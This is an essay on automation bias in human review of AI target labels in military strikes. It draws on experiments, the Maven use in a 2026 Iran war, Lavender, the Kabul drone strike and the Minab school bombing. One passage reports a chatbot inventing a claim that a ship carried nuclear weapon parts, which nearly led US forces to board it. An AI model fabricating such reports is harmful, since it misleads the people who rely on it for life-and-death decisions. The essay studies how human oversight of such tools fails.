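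On the images where the model was wrong, the trend reversed, and people noticed a smaller share of its errors when it was more accurate overall. They also answered faster, which suggests they searched less carefully. This happened in two experiments, one with a mixture of errors and one in which each model made only false alarms or only misses.

A lower catch rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes in total. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 images and the user corrects 15, leaving 5. A better model makes 5 errors and the user corrects 2, leaving 3. Fewer mistakes remain, even though the catch rate has fallen from 75 to 40 percent. But this is another reason not to apply a catch rate measured with old software to a new model, because a commander who still assumed 75 percent would expect about one remaining mistake from the second model instead of three.

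People were worse at catching misses than false alarms. They only had to look inside the box to catch a false alarm, but they had to search the whole image to catch a miss. They often failed to find more than half of the targets the model had left unmarked. Gastelum and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold, which produces fewer misses but more false alarms. That is sensible for nuclear inspectors, who can ask a colleague about a suspicious building, but riskier for targeting, where a false alarm that gets past the reviewer can get someone killed.

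A second task compared novices with a small group of Sandia's experts on the nuclear fuel cycle. Both groups looked for cooling towers in photographs that also contained smokestacks and windmills, with a model that was right 80 percent of the time. Novices did worse with a wrong answer from the model than with no model. Experts did no worse, and they still benefited when the model was right. This fits the brain-scan results described earlier. However, Gastelum and colleagues expect experts to behave more like novices when they face unfamiliar equipment. For example, an analyst who has studied Russian launchers for years may find another country's new launcher unfamiliar.

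Even experts with plenty of time can read the same image differently. In *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), people counted four-door sedans in blurry satellite pictures with the help of an AI count. Two professional imagery analysts had first counted the cars themselves to establish the correct numbers. They agreed 92 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. A reviewer's disagreement with the AI therefore does not prove that the AI is wrong.

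Hood also found that people misjudged their own reliance on the AI. Those who received a more detailed AI output reported relying on it more, but their answers were no closer to the AI's. To find out whether its reviewers follow the software too readily, an armed force therefore has to test them on cases with known answers rather than ask them.

### Looking at contrary evidence without using it

A paired display makes the evidence available, but a person can look at it and still accept the machine's wrong answer. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes an experiment in which 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to repair it. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its data for ten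 seconds.

These students knew how to make the check. They had spent about four hours learning to diagnose the faults without the aid, and only those who passed a test took part. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfectly reliable and told them to always cross-check it. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one.

Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong answer. Six of them had not opened all the data they needed, which is the mistake a paired display is supposed to prevent. The other five had opened all of it. When the researchers questioned those five immediately afterwards, four seemed not to have taken in what they had looked at, and one had apparently noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway.

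Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call what those four students did "looking-but-not-seeing". The students still went through the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to the results. In earlier studies with the same simulation, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had checked too little, but in some groups up to half of those who followed it had looked at all the relevant data.

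The numbers are small, and the evidence consisted of readings and graphs. A photograph of pipes may be easier to take in than a flow rate that is slightly too low. But most students in the block-model experiment by Warden and colleagues selected a look-alike directly in front of them, so seeing the objects does not guarantee a correct choice.

An armed force could monitor the check with software that records whether a reviewer opened the image and kept it on the screen for ten seconds, but all five students who opened everything would have passed that test. Asking the reviewer to mark the launch tube, as suggested earlier, or type a short description of it would give better evidence that they compared the picture with the label. A tired reviewer could still start typing the same words every time.

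People may find it harder to correct a wrong AI answer when the machine also recommends an action. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than without it, although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as naming the problem. By analogy, a reviewer might find it harder to reject "missile launcher" if the screen has already proposed a weapon to destroy it. But when Manzey and colleagues compared three levels of automation in the spacecraft simulation, the students over-relied on the aid to a similar degree at every level, so this risk is uncertain.

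### Practice with known machine errors

In the spacecraft experiment, 44 of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of them accepted the wrong diagnosis it gave at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. All 88 had received the same warning, so seeing the aid fail reduced acceptance beyond any effect of the warning.

The students who had seen the aid make an error opened 97 percent of the relevant data before accepting later diagnoses, compared with 92 percent for the other students, and took no longer to decide. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the first failure. It recovered slowly as the aid got later cases right, but stayed below the other group's until that group also saw a failure.

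It is unclear how long the protection lasts. Among students who saw an early failure, none of the 22 who then saw five correct diagnoses made the error at the end, while 2 of the 22 who saw twenty did. That difference could be the start of a decline or chance. The experiment covered a single session, and a reviewer may work with the same classifier for months. Manzey and colleagues report that earlier studies also found more careless checking among people who had never seen the aid fail in training, which makes the basic finding more credible than it would be from eleven errors alone.

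For target classification, an armed force could build the practice set from its own confirmed false alarms. It should choose convincing ones, because an obvious error, such as a cloud labelled as a school bus, doesn't teach reviewers to look closely at a truck labelled as a launcher. The set also needs real launchers, as a fair test of a display does, or reviewers could learn to reject everything. Continuing the practice after training, with known cases at regular intervals, would also show whether the catch rate was falling.

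### Answering before seeing the label

Some of the earliest evidence on letting reviewers judge an image before it is marked comes from experiments for the US Army. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) showed students about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for three quarters of a second, and about half contained a camouflaged soldier. A "contrast detector" reported whether a soldier was present.

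*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* also reports an experiment in which the students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. The detector was right about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. The researchers measured error by how often a student's answers and confidence ratings would rank a slide without a soldier above a slide with one. The error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, with the same pattern at all three accuracy levels.

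Dzindolet and colleagues interpret the difference as overuse of the detector, which is only partly fair. Someone who has seen a slide for less than a second should usually defer to a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, and will then make most of their mistakes when it is wrong. Deferring as much to the version that is right 60 percent of the time would be harder to justify.

In the other experiments, students recorded their answer and their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81 percent still chose their own answers. In one experiment, nearly a quarter of participants explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

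Answering first seems to have turned overuse of the detector into underuse. The comparison is loose, because one experiment measured errors on individual slides and the others measured a single choice at the end. The financial stakes were also low, since giving up a detector that was right 90 percent of the time would cost a student who was right 80 percent of the time 50 cents on average. But the result fits the common experience that people defend an answer once they have committed to it.

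This stubbornness can lead to avoidable errors. Suppose a reviewer identifies 77 percent of vehicles correctly, a classifier identifies 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 vehicles, they would disagree on roughly 28, with the classifier right on about 21 and the reviewer on about 8 (the figures are rounded). A reviewer who always kept their first answer would be wrong in nearly three quarters of these disagreements, while one who always accepted the classifier's answer would catch none of its errors.

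A first answer is better used to identify cases that need more work. In this example, the 28 disagreements between the reviewer and the classifier include about 8 of the classifier's 10 errors, so another analyst or a new picture could be reserved for those cases. The reviewer and the classifier both got the other two vehicles wrong. They would share more errors if the same blurred images misled both of them.

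Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the 8 percent rate applies only to people who had already committed to an answer. It might have been higher among people who saw the advice first. The randomised study of trainee teachers described earlier compared the two orders, and its results favoured answering first. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, for the view that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently. Together, these sources give reasonable support for answering first, but a direct test with military imagery would be more convincing.

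### Honest information about reliability

Telling reviewers how accurate the classifier is takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested, although it was no more accurate than the other adviser. A description of testing can therefore make reviewers more willing to accept a label, even if the description is misleading. A supplier's accuracy figure from a favourable test set could have the same effect.

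Accurate figures on a detector's performance do not always change behaviour much. Most of Dzindolet and colleagues' students kept to their own answers after learning that the detector was far better than they were. In the other experiment, students received information about the detector's accuracy early on and over-relied on poor detectors as well as good ones. The researchers suggest that feedback after every trial might have worked better. Such feedback could also explain why the Sandia participants did respond to accuracy, since they could look inside each box and see whether the model was right.

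According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Canadian defence researchers told soldiers how reliable an automatic target detector was and how likely it was to detect a soldier rather than a civilian. Soldiers detected targets much better with the aid than without it. Those who knew the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. This may not be an improvement, because someone who knows that a detector labels too many people as soldiers should be more suspicious of that label.

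A single accuracy figure also doesn't help the reviewer choose which labels to doubt. It would be more useful to know that a classifier is right 90 percent of the time in open desert and 40 percent of the time in snow, or that it often mistakes pipes for launch tubes. The reviewer could then look more closely at images that show snow or long loads. None of these experiments tested information that specific, and an armed force could supply it only if it kept checking the classifier's labels against what the objects turned out to be.

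## What happens to the check when time is short

A reviewer in a war has many labels to check, and some of the labelled vehicles may drive off or fire before anyone has finished checking them. Rushing harms some parts of the visual check more than others. The remedy also depends on why time is short. An armed force can train more reviewers if there are too many labels to check, but it can't control how long a launcher stays in place.

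### Where five minutes go

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to fully check the truck labelled "missile launcher" but has only 20 seconds. The times in this table are invented to show how the check might shrink.

| Step | Full check | Hurried check |
|---|---|---|
| Find the object in the image | 5 s | 4 s |
| Compare it with the label | 40 s | 12 s |
| Look at its surroundings | 60 s | none |
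| Consult a second source | 165 s | none |
| Decide and record the decision | 30 s | 4 s |

Consulting a second source takes longest because the reviewer has to open another file, request a new picture or wait for a colleague to answer. It is also the easiest step to skip, since the "accept" button works without it. Reviewers probably stop checking the surroundings next, and they only glance at the image to compare it with the label. In 20 seconds, a reviewer may see a long load on a flatbed, but not the building site up the road or last month's picture of a dozen similar trucks.

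Fine detail in a picture takes longer to see than the object it belongs to. In *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search*, Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed people short clips of simulated aerial scenery. Half of the clips contained a person, and about half of those people held a weapon. In one experiment, 11 participants could look freely around each clip for 0.2 to 3.2 seconds, and they needed more time to detect the weapon than to detect the person. A hurried reviewer may likewise find the right vehicle but still be unsure about the detail that makes it a target.

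Deza and colleagues modelled the way accuracy grows with time. In their curve, sensitivity (d′) rises quickly at first and then levels off:

d′(t) = α(1 − e^(−βt))

Here t is the looking time, α is the best the person could do with unlimited time, and β sets how fast they get there. With unlimited time, the reviewer from the worked example could reach a d′ of 2.12 and catch 80 percent of the false alarms while accepting 90 percent of the launchers. If that reviewer gets halfway to 2.12 in ten seconds, the catch rate is 25 percent after 5 seconds, 41 percent after 10, 62 percent after 20 and 79 percent after a minute. The ten seconds is a guess, and real imagery could be much slower to read than clips of a few seconds. But the curve suggests that staring at one picture for five minutes adds little. The longer check is worthwhile because the surroundings and the second source provide evidence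 that the picture lacks.

Rejecting a label also tends to take longer than accepting it. In the toy-block experiment by Warden and colleagues, catching a wrong arrow took about 41 seconds and following it about 11. A 20-second limit would probably have cut off many of the searches that exposed the error but few of those that ended in a mistake. What the software does when time runs out therefore matters. If it passes unanswered labels along, a reviewer who hesitates has in effect approved the target, whereas holding those labels only causes a delay.

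### How many reviewers it takes

Checking 1,000 candidate targets for five minutes each takes about 83 person-hours, a day's work for 11 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person can check them all in under six hours. The shorter check saves about ten reviewers a day, a small saving for a force striking hundreds of targets.

The workload grows if most candidates never become targets. If one candidate in ten leads to a strike, 1,000 strikes require 10,000 checks. At five minutes each, those checks would take 833 hours, or 105 people working about eight hours each. Requiring two people to check every label independently would double both figures.

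Labels also arrive in bursts. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can handle 12 an hour. If an average of 11 arrive per hour, at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 27 minutes before a check starts, even though the reviewer is idle 8 percent of the time. With two reviewers sharing the queue, the average wait falls to under a minute. A staffing plan that keeps everyone busy all day therefore creates long waits, which put pressure on reviewers to hurry.

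Extra reviewers cannot shorten a single check by much. One person can study the image while another looks for a second source, but somebody still has to combine what they find. The delay hardly matters for a factory, which will still be there the next day. A mobile launcher may leave within minutes, and the check has to be finished before then, however large the team is.

### Experiments with a countdown

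Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, also read images under time pressure. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained people to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pictures. The participants first worked without help, then judged the same pictures two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the pictures had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real detector that did well on about half of the pictures and made large errors on many of the others, which came from unfamiliar datasets.

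Without the AI, the average error was 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with one, a difference that only just passed a one-sided statistical test. With the AI, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. On average, the AI reduced error by more than the countdown increased it.

The results look worse for decisions with a cutoff. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also recorded whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that cutoff. The AI led people to correct a wrong answer 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times. A decision to strike is also yes or no, so a smaller average error could likewise hide an increase in wrong decisions.

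People abandoned a right answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each, or about 7 percent. But in those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the pictures, people also moved closer to the AI's estimate with the countdown. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate, they scored 0.55 with the countdown and 0.49 without it.

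The 7 percent understates how easily a wrong AI answer misled people, because the 280 estimates include many for which the AI was right or the person was already wrong. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for a quarter of the pictures, people would have abandoned a right answer in at least 27 percent of the cases where it could mislead them. The 7 percent could also overstate the AI's influence, because experts often disagree about these percentages and some participants might have changed their answers after two weeks without any AI. A second unaided round would have shown how many. Hurried estimates may also vary more from one round to the next, which alone could raise the reliance score.

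Earlier findings conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on an automated aid under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on one less. Both results make sense, because following advice saves the time needed to examine the evidence, but reading and weighing advice also takes time, so a hurried person may go with a first impression. Agreeing is probably quicker on most targeting screens, because a reviewer can read a label printed beside the truck at a glance, but confirming this would require an experiment with such a screen.

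The countdown also differed from normal working conditions. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of samples waiting for them. A reviewer with a queue faces the same kind of pressure, but can spend ten seconds on an obvious launcher and ten minutes on a doubtful one. A fixed limit for each picture, like the 7 or 10 seconds in the West Point test, prevents this adjustment. It also cannot reproduce the fatigue a reviewer feels by the 400th label of the day.

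Software can save some time without rushing anyone. Deza and colleagues built their aid because people leave some images too early and stare too long at others that contain nothing. The aid tracks the person's eyes, estimates how much of the available information they have taken in, and recommends either moving on or looking at a part of the image they have missed. The researchers based its timing on how long people needed to detect the weapon, because the shorter time needed to detect a person would have ended searches too soon.

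With the aid, people searched about 1.5 times as efficiently and were just as accurate. If the whole five-minute check sped up by that much, 1,000 candidates would take 56 person-hours instead of 83. The real saving would be smaller, because a box already shows the reviewer where to look and the aid doesn't speed up checking a second source. Eye tracking is also limited because some people look at all the evidence and still don't take it in, as the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues showed.

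### The case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to want faster decisions, because a launcher that survives another ten minutes may fire at a city. Two people familiar with Maven's use in Iran told the Washington Post that combining it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had reduced Iran's ability to strike back (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*).

A larger war would leave even less time. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine that targeting procedures built for fighting insurgents are unlikely to suit a war with a rival such as China. Drone crews hunting a few insurgents could sometimes watch one house for days, which is impossible with thousands of targets spread across an ocean.

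Speed can also leave more time for judgement if the software takes over the right part of the work. In the five-minute example, the reviewer spends 165 seconds on the second source. If software could find the right file in ten seconds, the full check would take under two and a half minutes, and reviewers could check 1,000 candidates in about 40 person-hours without skipping a step. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from a Canadian think tank, lists a lighter mental burden on staff among the benefits that supporters expect from military AI. Whether reviewers get that benefit depends on whether commanders give them the time saved or use it to strike more targets.

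### Maven and the pace of strikes in Iran

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency is that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues report this, citing a 2024 publication by Probasco, but they give no error rates for either group, so the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller team caught as many mistakes.

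A team of 20 would also have little time for careful checks at the pace of a large war. Working eight-hour shifts, the team has 160 person-hours a day. Checking 1,000 candidates for five minutes each would use just over half of those hours, and having two people check each one would take more hours than the team has.

The war with Iran reached that pace at once. According to Just Security, an American website on law and security, the US reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. The Washington Post reported that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March 2026, the twelfth day of the war, or about 460 a day. Stanley's figure of 13,000 Maven-assisted strikes in 38 days implies that the pace later fell to about 290 a day.

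A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer because many people can work at the same time and much of the checking should happen before a war. The Israeli military said the US and Israel had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites in advance.

American commanders describe the gain in speed differently. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that with AI, work that once took hours or even days could now take seconds. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that coordinating targeting across the region now took hours instead of weeks. These figures must describe different stages of the work, and none of them measures how long a person spent looking at an image.

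The number of strikes did not by itself rule out careful checks. At five minutes per target, five reviewers could check 460 targets a day, which is about 38 hours of work. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed only 11 reviewers. If reviewers lacked time, the more likely reasons are that they had to check many more candidate targets than were struck, that too few of them had the right skills, or that other parts of the process had fallen behind.

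There are signs of a backlog. One person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the analysts who keep target records up to date. Three others said that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the campaign's speed and scale. The military was sending in more analysts to vet targets, and planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. These sources were anonymous and mostly described what might have happened. More time would not have helped with every failure. According to Just Security, recent reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab.

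Cooper also said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That can be true whether the check takes five minutes or two seconds. Witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts and a governance institute raised this problem in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

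The warning fits the experiments, in which people approved wrong answers even with the evidence in front of them. But it is an argument about risk, so it can't be used to determine how often hurried approvals went wrong in Iran. That would require the military to publish how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected. A rejection rate near zero at 20 seconds per label would be a bad sign unless the labels were almost perfect.

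### Lavender and the 20-second check

The 20-second check is best known from reports about Lavender, an Israeli decision support system. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, repeats the report that Israel had a list of 37,000 targets in Gaza and that some soldiers had just 20 seconds to approve each one. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, describes the approvals as "a few seconds of rubber-stamping" and attributes the account to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet.

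In April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants, called its software a tool for analysts, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later article by Dwoskin (2024), conclude that the early accounts of soldiers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote and don't address the wider controversy. The public has conflicting accounts from soldiers and officials but no logs of how long the approvals took, so the report that some took 20 seconds remains disputed.

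The two explanations imply different remedies. If soldiers had only 20 seconds, a longer check could catch more errors. If commanders accepted names with a low confidence score, more wrong names entered the list, and even a careful analyst who followed the commanders' standard would have approved many of them. Both could be true, and each problem would then make the other worse.

A shortage of staff would be a weak excuse for 20-second checks. Checking 37,000 names at that speed would take about 206 person-hours, while five-minute checks would take about 3,083. Ten analysts working eight-hour shifts could finish the short checks in three days and the longer ones in 39. The war lasted far longer than 39 days, although five minutes would not be enough to investigate someone's role in an armed group.

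Lavender also differs from the systems that paired displays are meant for. It helped people search databases of suspected fighters, and a photograph cannot confirm that someone belongs to an armed group. Operators with more time would have needed to spend it on other kinds of evidence.

### Ways to protect the check

One way to stop instant approvals is to set a minimum time by law. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a five-second window for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks people or platforms such as vehicles. Commanders could waive the window when operations required it. The proposal excludes defences against incoming rockets, shells and missiles, because some of these defences must react within milliseconds and their targets are projectiles already in flight.

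Five seconds may be enough to stop a mistaken attack that a person is already watching, but it is too short for a visual check. Reviewers would catch only a quarter of the false alarms in the example above. With a one-minute minimum, they would catch 79 percent of them, and checking 1,000 labels would take about 17 person-hours, which is work for three people. Reviewers may still think about something else while they wait for the button to light up, so a minimum works better if they also have to mark the launch tube or describe the load.

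Adding reviewers can shorten a long queue, and spare capacity matters more than the average workload suggests. But a force needs extra reviewers most in the opening days of a war, when new staff have had no practice and the classifier may be in unfamiliar terrain. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that unskilled reviewers would rely more heavily on the software. CIGI argues that reviewers need training, authority and institutional support as well as time. A force that wants to add reviewers during a war therefore has to train them beforehand.

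The force could also spend more time on doubtful cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are false alarms and, as before, operators catch 62 percent of them with a 20-second look and 79 percent with a one-minute look. Suppose also that they catch 95 percent with a five-minute check using a second source. The force could give five minutes to the 200 most doubtful labels and 20 seconds to the rest.

| How reviewers spend their time | Person-hours | False alarms caught |
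|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds for every label | 6 | 62 |
| One minute for every label | 17 | 79 |
| Priority for doubtful labels, which include 60 of the false alarms | 21 | 82 |
| Priority for doubtful labels, which include 10 of the false alarms | 21 | 65 |
| Five minutes for every label | 83 | 95 |

Giving doubtful labels more time works better than giving every label one minute only if more than about half of the false alarms are among the doubtful ones. Sorting labels by the classifier's confidence score may not achieve that, because the truck with a score of 0.81 would be in the 20-second group. Other signs of doubt could help, such as snow on the ground, a disagreement with the reviewer's first answer, or a type of object that the software has often confused before. The likely harm should count as well, so that an object beside a block of flats gets a full check even when its score is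 high. Maven already ranks targets by importance, according to the Washington Post, but the most important target is not necessarily the one whose label most needs checking.

Verification is the first step dropped when time is short, and a bill in Congress would require it. *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) reports that Democratic and Republican members of the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July 2026, which would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. If each check took 165 seconds, the requirement would add about 46 person-hours per 1,000 targets. Its value would depend on what counts as a non-AI source. A new report from an observer would add evidence, but a second look at the blurred photograph the classifier used might repeat its mistake.

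The most direct way to keep strikes to a number that reviewers can check is to make fewer of them. Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts can give five minutes each to 960 candidates a day, and a commander could set that as the limit. Some groups want to go much further. In June 2026, many organisations signed the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, which warns that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In the same month, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would end the hurried approval of AI labels, but operators would also lose the software's help in spotting launchers and bystanders.

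Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, takes a middle position. He told the Washington Post that as the tempo of a war rises, there have to be checks that catch mistakes before they kill civilians. A limit on strikes would be least disruptive for buildings and other fixed sites, because strikes on them can usually wait a day for a full check. Commanders could then keep the short deadlines for launchers that are about to fire or move, where a delay is most likely to get people killed.

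## What sensor imagery cannot show about a target

Giving operators more time to check an image helps only if the image contains the information they need. A decision to strike depends on what an object looks like, what it is, how people use it now, and whether the law allows an attack on it. Sensor imagery is best for establishing what the object looks like. The invented examples in this table show how much can remain unresolved after that.

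| What the picture shows | What the object is | How people use it now | What this means for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long tube on a flatbed truck | A load of steel pipes | To supply a building site | The truck is civilian |
| A missile launcher under a net | An inflatable copy | To draw fire away from real launchers | A strike wastes a weapon and may hurt people nearby |
| A block of flats | A block of flats | As homes, with an enemy command post in the basement | Someone must weigh the command post against the residents |
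| A warehouse near a port | A warehouse | As a shelter for families who have fled the fighting | A strike would kill civilians |

A careful reviewer could wrongly accept the label "missile launcher" for both the pipes and the inflatable copy. The labels "block of flats" and "warehouse" would be correct but would omit the command post and the families, which matter most to the decision.

A clear picture of a tank or a destroyer usually shows what it is and what it is for, because civilians don't use either. Even so, the tank may be a wreck or its crew may be surrendering. Vans, houses, warehouses and office buildings look the same whoever uses them, so a visual check is much stronger evidence in a tank battle than in a town.

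Some claims about a target concern things a camera can't see. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, mentions an American analyst whose chatbot invented a report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. A sharp photograph would have confirmed that the ship existed and where it was heading, which might have made the false report more convincing without providing evidence about the cargo.

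### People and classifiers recognise different things

The reviewer of a paired display performs a different recognition task from the classifier, although the display can make the two tasks look the same. A classifier trained only on launchers, trucks and tanks cannot label a building as a school, however obvious the playground is. A person can recognise a school from a football pitch, painted walls and a separate gate, even if nobody has mentioned schools, because people know how children spend their day.

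Boredom doesn't make a classifier less accurate, and it can compare two images pixel by pixel across a whole country. It is therefore well suited to detecting a new wall, though a person is better placed to work out why somebody built it.

A reviewer contributes most by asking questions the classifier was never trained to answer, such as why a launcher would park beside a cement mixer. A screen that shows a label with only "accept" and "reject" beneath it encourages the reviewer to ask the narrower question of whether the object looks like a launcher.

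### Detail, angle and decoys

The Johnson criteria, a rule of thumb from US Army research in the 1950s, set out how much detail people need for different judgements. For an even chance of success, an observer needs about two pixels across an object's narrower side to notice it, about eight to tell a truck from a tank, and about 13 to tell one type of truck from another. Seen from above, a truck 2.5 metres wide is roughly eight pixels wide in 30-centimetre satellite imagery. An analyst would have an even chance of recognising it as a truck, but would need pixels of about 20 centimetres to have the same chance of naming the type. Haze, clutter and netting raise these requirements.

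Sharper cameras help operators identify the pipes, but they cannot show the families inside the warehouse because the roof hides them. Thermal cameras cannot show people through a normal roof either.

The viewing angle can hide a feature that the resolution would otherwise reveal. From straight above, a bundle of pipes and a launch tube can both look like a long pale strip. From behind, the open ends of the pipes give them away. Walls are also hard to see from above. A wall 30 centimetres thick is only one pixel wide in 30-centimetre imagery, so analysts often rely on its shadow, whose length is:

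shadow length = height of the wall / tan(elevation of the sun)

The season affects how easily an analyst can see in satellite imagery that a wall divides a compound, because the length of the wall's shadow changes. In southern Iran, the midday sun stands about 86 degrees above the horizon in late June and about 40 degrees in late December. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the midday shadow of a 2.5-metre wall running east to west would be about half a pixel long in June (17 centimetres) and ten pixels long in December (three metres). Many imaging satellites pass over in mid-morning, when shadows are longer, but the season still makes a difference.

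Evidence can also lie outside the frame. A 60-metre-wide crop around a school building could leave out the playground, in much the same way that the crop of the truck left out the building site.

Decoys are harder to deal with because their builders copy the features that a reviewer looks for. In the worked example with 1,000 vehicles, the better reviewer's final list of 50 had 40.5 launchers and 9.5 trucks. If a third of those launchers were inflatable copies, only 27 vehicles on the list would be real launchers, or 54 percent instead of 81, even though the reviewer had missed nothing visible in the pictures. A thermal image may show that a decoy's engine is cold, but its builders can add a heater, and a real launcher that has stood still all night is cold too. Watching for movement over several days may be the only way to tell them apart.

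Camouflage makes a real weapon look like something harmless or like nothing at all. Matviyuk, a source quoted in an Air Force Times article on Ukrainian drone companies, said that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because all of them are camouflaged. A person looking at the same imagery may find a few more, but many will be just as hard for them to see.

### What the reviewer expects to see

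People interpret unclear images based on what they have already heard. One well-documented case is the 2021 American drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Drone crews and analysts were expecting a car bomb and followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They saw men load it with containers, which they thought held explosives but which probably held water. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

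Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed errors in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes). The footage showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought someone watching live could easily have missed the child.

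The people involved had hours of live video, so the mistake can't be explained by a lack of imagery or a 20-second deadline. More footage may even have made it worse. Each stop the driver made was ordinary for an aid worker, but observers who expected a bomber could count it as further proof that he was one.

In *Above the Law*, the legal scholar Shiri Krebs (2023) examined military investigations into mistaken attacks and argued that aerial images give decision-makers a persuasive but incomplete view of the ground. This is a serious problem for a paired display because people tend to treat a photograph as direct evidence and a label as someone's opinion. Much of a photograph's meaning comes from the words around it. The captions "suspect loads explosives" and "aid worker loads water" could both fit the Kabul footage.

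### The school at Minab

The 2026 bombing of a school in Iran involved an outdated description of a building, not an unclear picture. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports "at least one" missile.

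Early reports put the death toll at about 165 to 180, and later counts are somewhat lower. The prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Fifteen of the children were six years old.

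The UN investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the damage did not come from an attack on the base next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US military's preliminary inquiry found a targeting mistake, in which officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, 2026, carrying a New York Times report). The building had once been part of the base, and the target record still described it that way.

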